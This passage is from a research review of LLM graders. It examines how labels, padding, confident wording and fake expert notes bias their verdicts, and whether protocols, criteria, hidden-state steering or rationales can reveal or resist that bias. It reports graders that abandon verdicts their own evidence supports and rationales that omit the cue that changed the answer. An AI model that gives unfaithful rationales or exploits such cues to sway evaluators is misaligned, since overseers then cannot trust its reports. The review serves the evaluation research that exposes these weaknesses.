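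| Swapped | 86 / 14 / 0 | 78 / 8 / 14 | 6 / 6 / 89 |
| Placebo | 76 / 24 / 0 | 58 / 26 / 16 | 6 / 6 / 89 |

Adding labels changed the free verdicts greatly. When the labels were swapped, the graders still chose the first summary 86% of the time. If they simply favoured whichever summary carried the language-model label, they would have switched to the second. The paper mostly describes this as anchoring to the labels, which fits the results for the true labels but not for the swapped ones. We can safely conclude only that adding labels made the verdicts lopsided.

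The effect also depended on the texts differing in some way. In a separate test that used identical summaries with different labels, every grader declared a tie in at least 97% of cases.

The reveal-after results are also hard to interpret. Graders changed 76% to 85% of their free verdicts when they saw the true labels, compared with 5% to 22% under Proof-Before-Preference. But Mistral-7B had always chosen the first summary, under both the true and the swapped labels, and it changed 76% of its free verdicts after the reveal. A correction may prompt a grader to change its answer whatever the correction is.

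### Did the criteria help?

Without labels, criterion-guided graders declared a tie in 76% of cases, which is sensible for pairs this similar. With true labels, ties fell to 14% and the share of verdicts for the first summary rose by 64 percentage points, compared with 42 points for free verdicts. The paper concludes that criteria amplified the bias, but part of that difference arises because free-verdict graders already chose the first summary about half the time, so their share could rise by at most 49 points. With true labels, they also chose the first summary more often than the criterion-guided graders did.

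Tests of writing style are stronger evidence against the criteria. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text, which moved free verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points, verdicts with criteria by 9 to 14 and Proof-Before-Preference verdicts by at most 2. Making one summary sound more confident had nearly the same effects.

Conciseness was one of the four criteria, so padding should have counted against a summary, but the graders may have treated the extra words as completeness. If so, the criteria made the bias look more like sound grading, because calling a summary "more complete" appears to apply the rubric, while favoring it for being "longer" would look like a mistake. The graders' explanations also echoed the padding more often with criteria (48% to 70%) than without (30% to 55%).

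But the criterion-guided condition may not have involved much reasoning before the verdict. The paper describes notes and scores before the decision, whereas the printed prompt only names the criteria and puts the verdict before the explanation. The result is therefore a reason for caution about adding criteria to a prompt, but weaker evidence about rationales that work through those criteria before a score.

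The printed prompt for Proof-Before-Preference tells the grader to rely on its notes but also includes the documents, summaries and labels, so only that instruction keeps the grader from using them again when it scores. A stricter version would send only the notes to a separate scoring call. The score would then have to follow from the notes, as the decision link requires, though a label could still influence which passages the grader cites in them.

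### Is a grader that resists cues a better grader?

Proof-Before-Preference produced almost the same verdicts in all four conditions, mainly because about 89% of them were ties. Resistance to labels therefore doesn't show that a grader is useful, since a program that always answered "tie" would be even more resistant.

A tie was usually the right answer for these pairs. Two people independently compared the summaries of 100 sampled documents, and one declared a tie for 94 of them and the other for 92. Proof-Before-Preference therefore had the tie rate closest to theirs. The paper doesn't report whether it declared ties on the same pairs as they did, so the similar rates don't establish agreement.

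We also don't know whether graders using the protocol can identify a clearly better summary. When the graders compared a language model's summary with one from an extractive program, they chose the language model's almost every time, but the paper doesn't break those results down by protocol. The best related evidence comes from Hong and colleagues' RULERS system, where removing the evidence stage lowered agreement with human scores only slightly, so locked evidence probably improves agreement only a little.

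### Graders that gather their own evidence

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders resist a misleading cue when they can check the facts themselves. The graders could run code, query databases and inspect files. They had to decide whether another model had completed a task, and automatic tests supplied the correct answer.

Each grader judged a case three times without a cue, then three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of a grader's correct verdicts, depending on the grader and test set. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

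One task was to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The grader confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and gave the work 0.99. With the note added, it again confirmed all 200 rows but deferred to the expert and failed the work with a score of 0.70.

In a related test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note that asserted a fault had far more effect than one that asked the grader to check for it. Confident wording and an expert source made the effect stronger. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

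A panel of three models, one of which was also among the graders, compared the runs with and without the note to classify the errors. For the two Claude graders, 67% to 75% of the overturned verdicts showed what Brown and colleagues call over-trust, in which the grader investigated properly, stated the correct conclusion and then gave a verdict that contradicted it. The two open-weight graders more often invented evidence or stopped looking too early.

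Over-trust is an unusually clear failure of the decision link, since the grader's own reasons supported the right verdict. It's also easier to catch than a hidden preference for recent stories, because someone who reads the whole record will see that the findings and the verdict conflict.

Requiring evidence did little to stop the note from overturning correct verdicts. One remedy required Claude Sonnet 4.6 to list the task's requirements, cite an observation for each, and pass the work only if every requirement had support. This is close to a criterion-bound rationale, but it reduced the share of correct verdicts overturned only from 18% to 16%. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews reduced it to 5%.

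Both remedies also made the grader less likely to correct its mistakes. The note always contradicted the grader's original verdict, so it was right whenever the grader had been wrong. Without a remedy, the note led the grader to correct 30% of its wrong verdicts. That fell to 12% with the warning and 19% with the evidence requirement. The people who wrote the warning also knew what kind of cue was coming, so the warning would probably work less well against an unexpected one.

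### Biases inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal a cue's influence when its rationales don't. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied seven kinds of cue, such as a note that most reviewers found an answer unhelpful. That note lowered the average score Llama-3.1-8B gave by 1.56 points on a ten-point scale. Across all seven graders, unfavourable cues lowered scores much more than favourable ones raised them.

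At each layer of a language model, a long list of numbers called the hidden state represents the text so far. The researchers recorded the hidden states of three open models for the same answers with and without a cue. From the differences, they estimated a direction $v$ for each kind of cue, and then added a multiple of it to the hidden state $h$ while the model was grading:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

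With a positive $\alpha$, the model scored a clean answer as if the cue were present. With a negative $\alpha$, a score that the cue had lowered returned almost to normal. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the effect didn't come merely from disturbing the model.

The hidden states also helped predict which scores a cue would lower. On three benchmarks not used in training, a linear predictor using these states had an AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. A language model that read only the text reached about 0.63. A developer with access to the grader's weights could therefore flag suspicious scores without relying on the rationale, but would have to fit the predictor to that grader.

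The bias towards penalising unfavourable cues persisted when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the prompts in the main experiments didn't ask for it. Those experiments show that changing the hidden state along this direction is enough to change a score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show that a cue normally works this way. The experiments also don't show what happens when a long rationale comes between the cue and the score.

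### Can an incomplete rationale still help?

No short explanation can list everything that influenced a score. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a rationale which omits a cue may be incomplete rather than false, and that the written reasoning can still contribute to the answer. With $z$ as the cue, the sum over rationales becomes

$$p(s \mid x, c, z) = \sum_r p(r \mid x, c, z)\; p(s \mid x, c, z, r)$$

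A cue can act through either factor. It may change which reasons the grader writes, for example by making the grader look harder for faults in a story labelled as machine-written. Those faults may be real and the score may follow from them, so both links can hold even though the label changed the outcome. Or the cue may change the score directly, regardless of the reasons the grader writes. Checking whether the rationale mentions the cue can't distinguish these cases.

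Zaman and Srivastava gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of their rationales didn't mention the hint. But in many settings, replacing such a rationale with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had some effect on the answer. Using a causal analysis, they also found that part of the hint's effect passed through rationales that never mentioned it.

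Their evidence that the models would mention the hint if they wrote more is less convincing. When Gemma-3-4B had 16 attempts, the chance that at least one of them mentioned the professor was close to 90%. If the attempts are independent and each has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, then

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

so a high figure over 16 attempts is compatible with silence in most of them. Someone who reads a single rationale would usually learn nothing about the hint. For hints hidden in metadata or in the formatting of examples, extra attempts hardly helped.

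A similar test on graders would show the grader a rationale written under one label, paired with the opposite label, and ask for a score. If the score stayed the same, the label had acted mainly through the rationale, and if it changed, the label had affected the score directly. None of the cue experiments on graders described here included this test.

A rationale may still improve the score even if it is incomplete. In the planted-error experiment by Jing and colleagues, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B responded more strongly to false sentences when they wrote their reasons first. To have this benefit, the rationale only has to help the grader notice the error, and it doesn't have to list every influence on the score. The same grader could still favour a text for its label without revealing this in its rationale.
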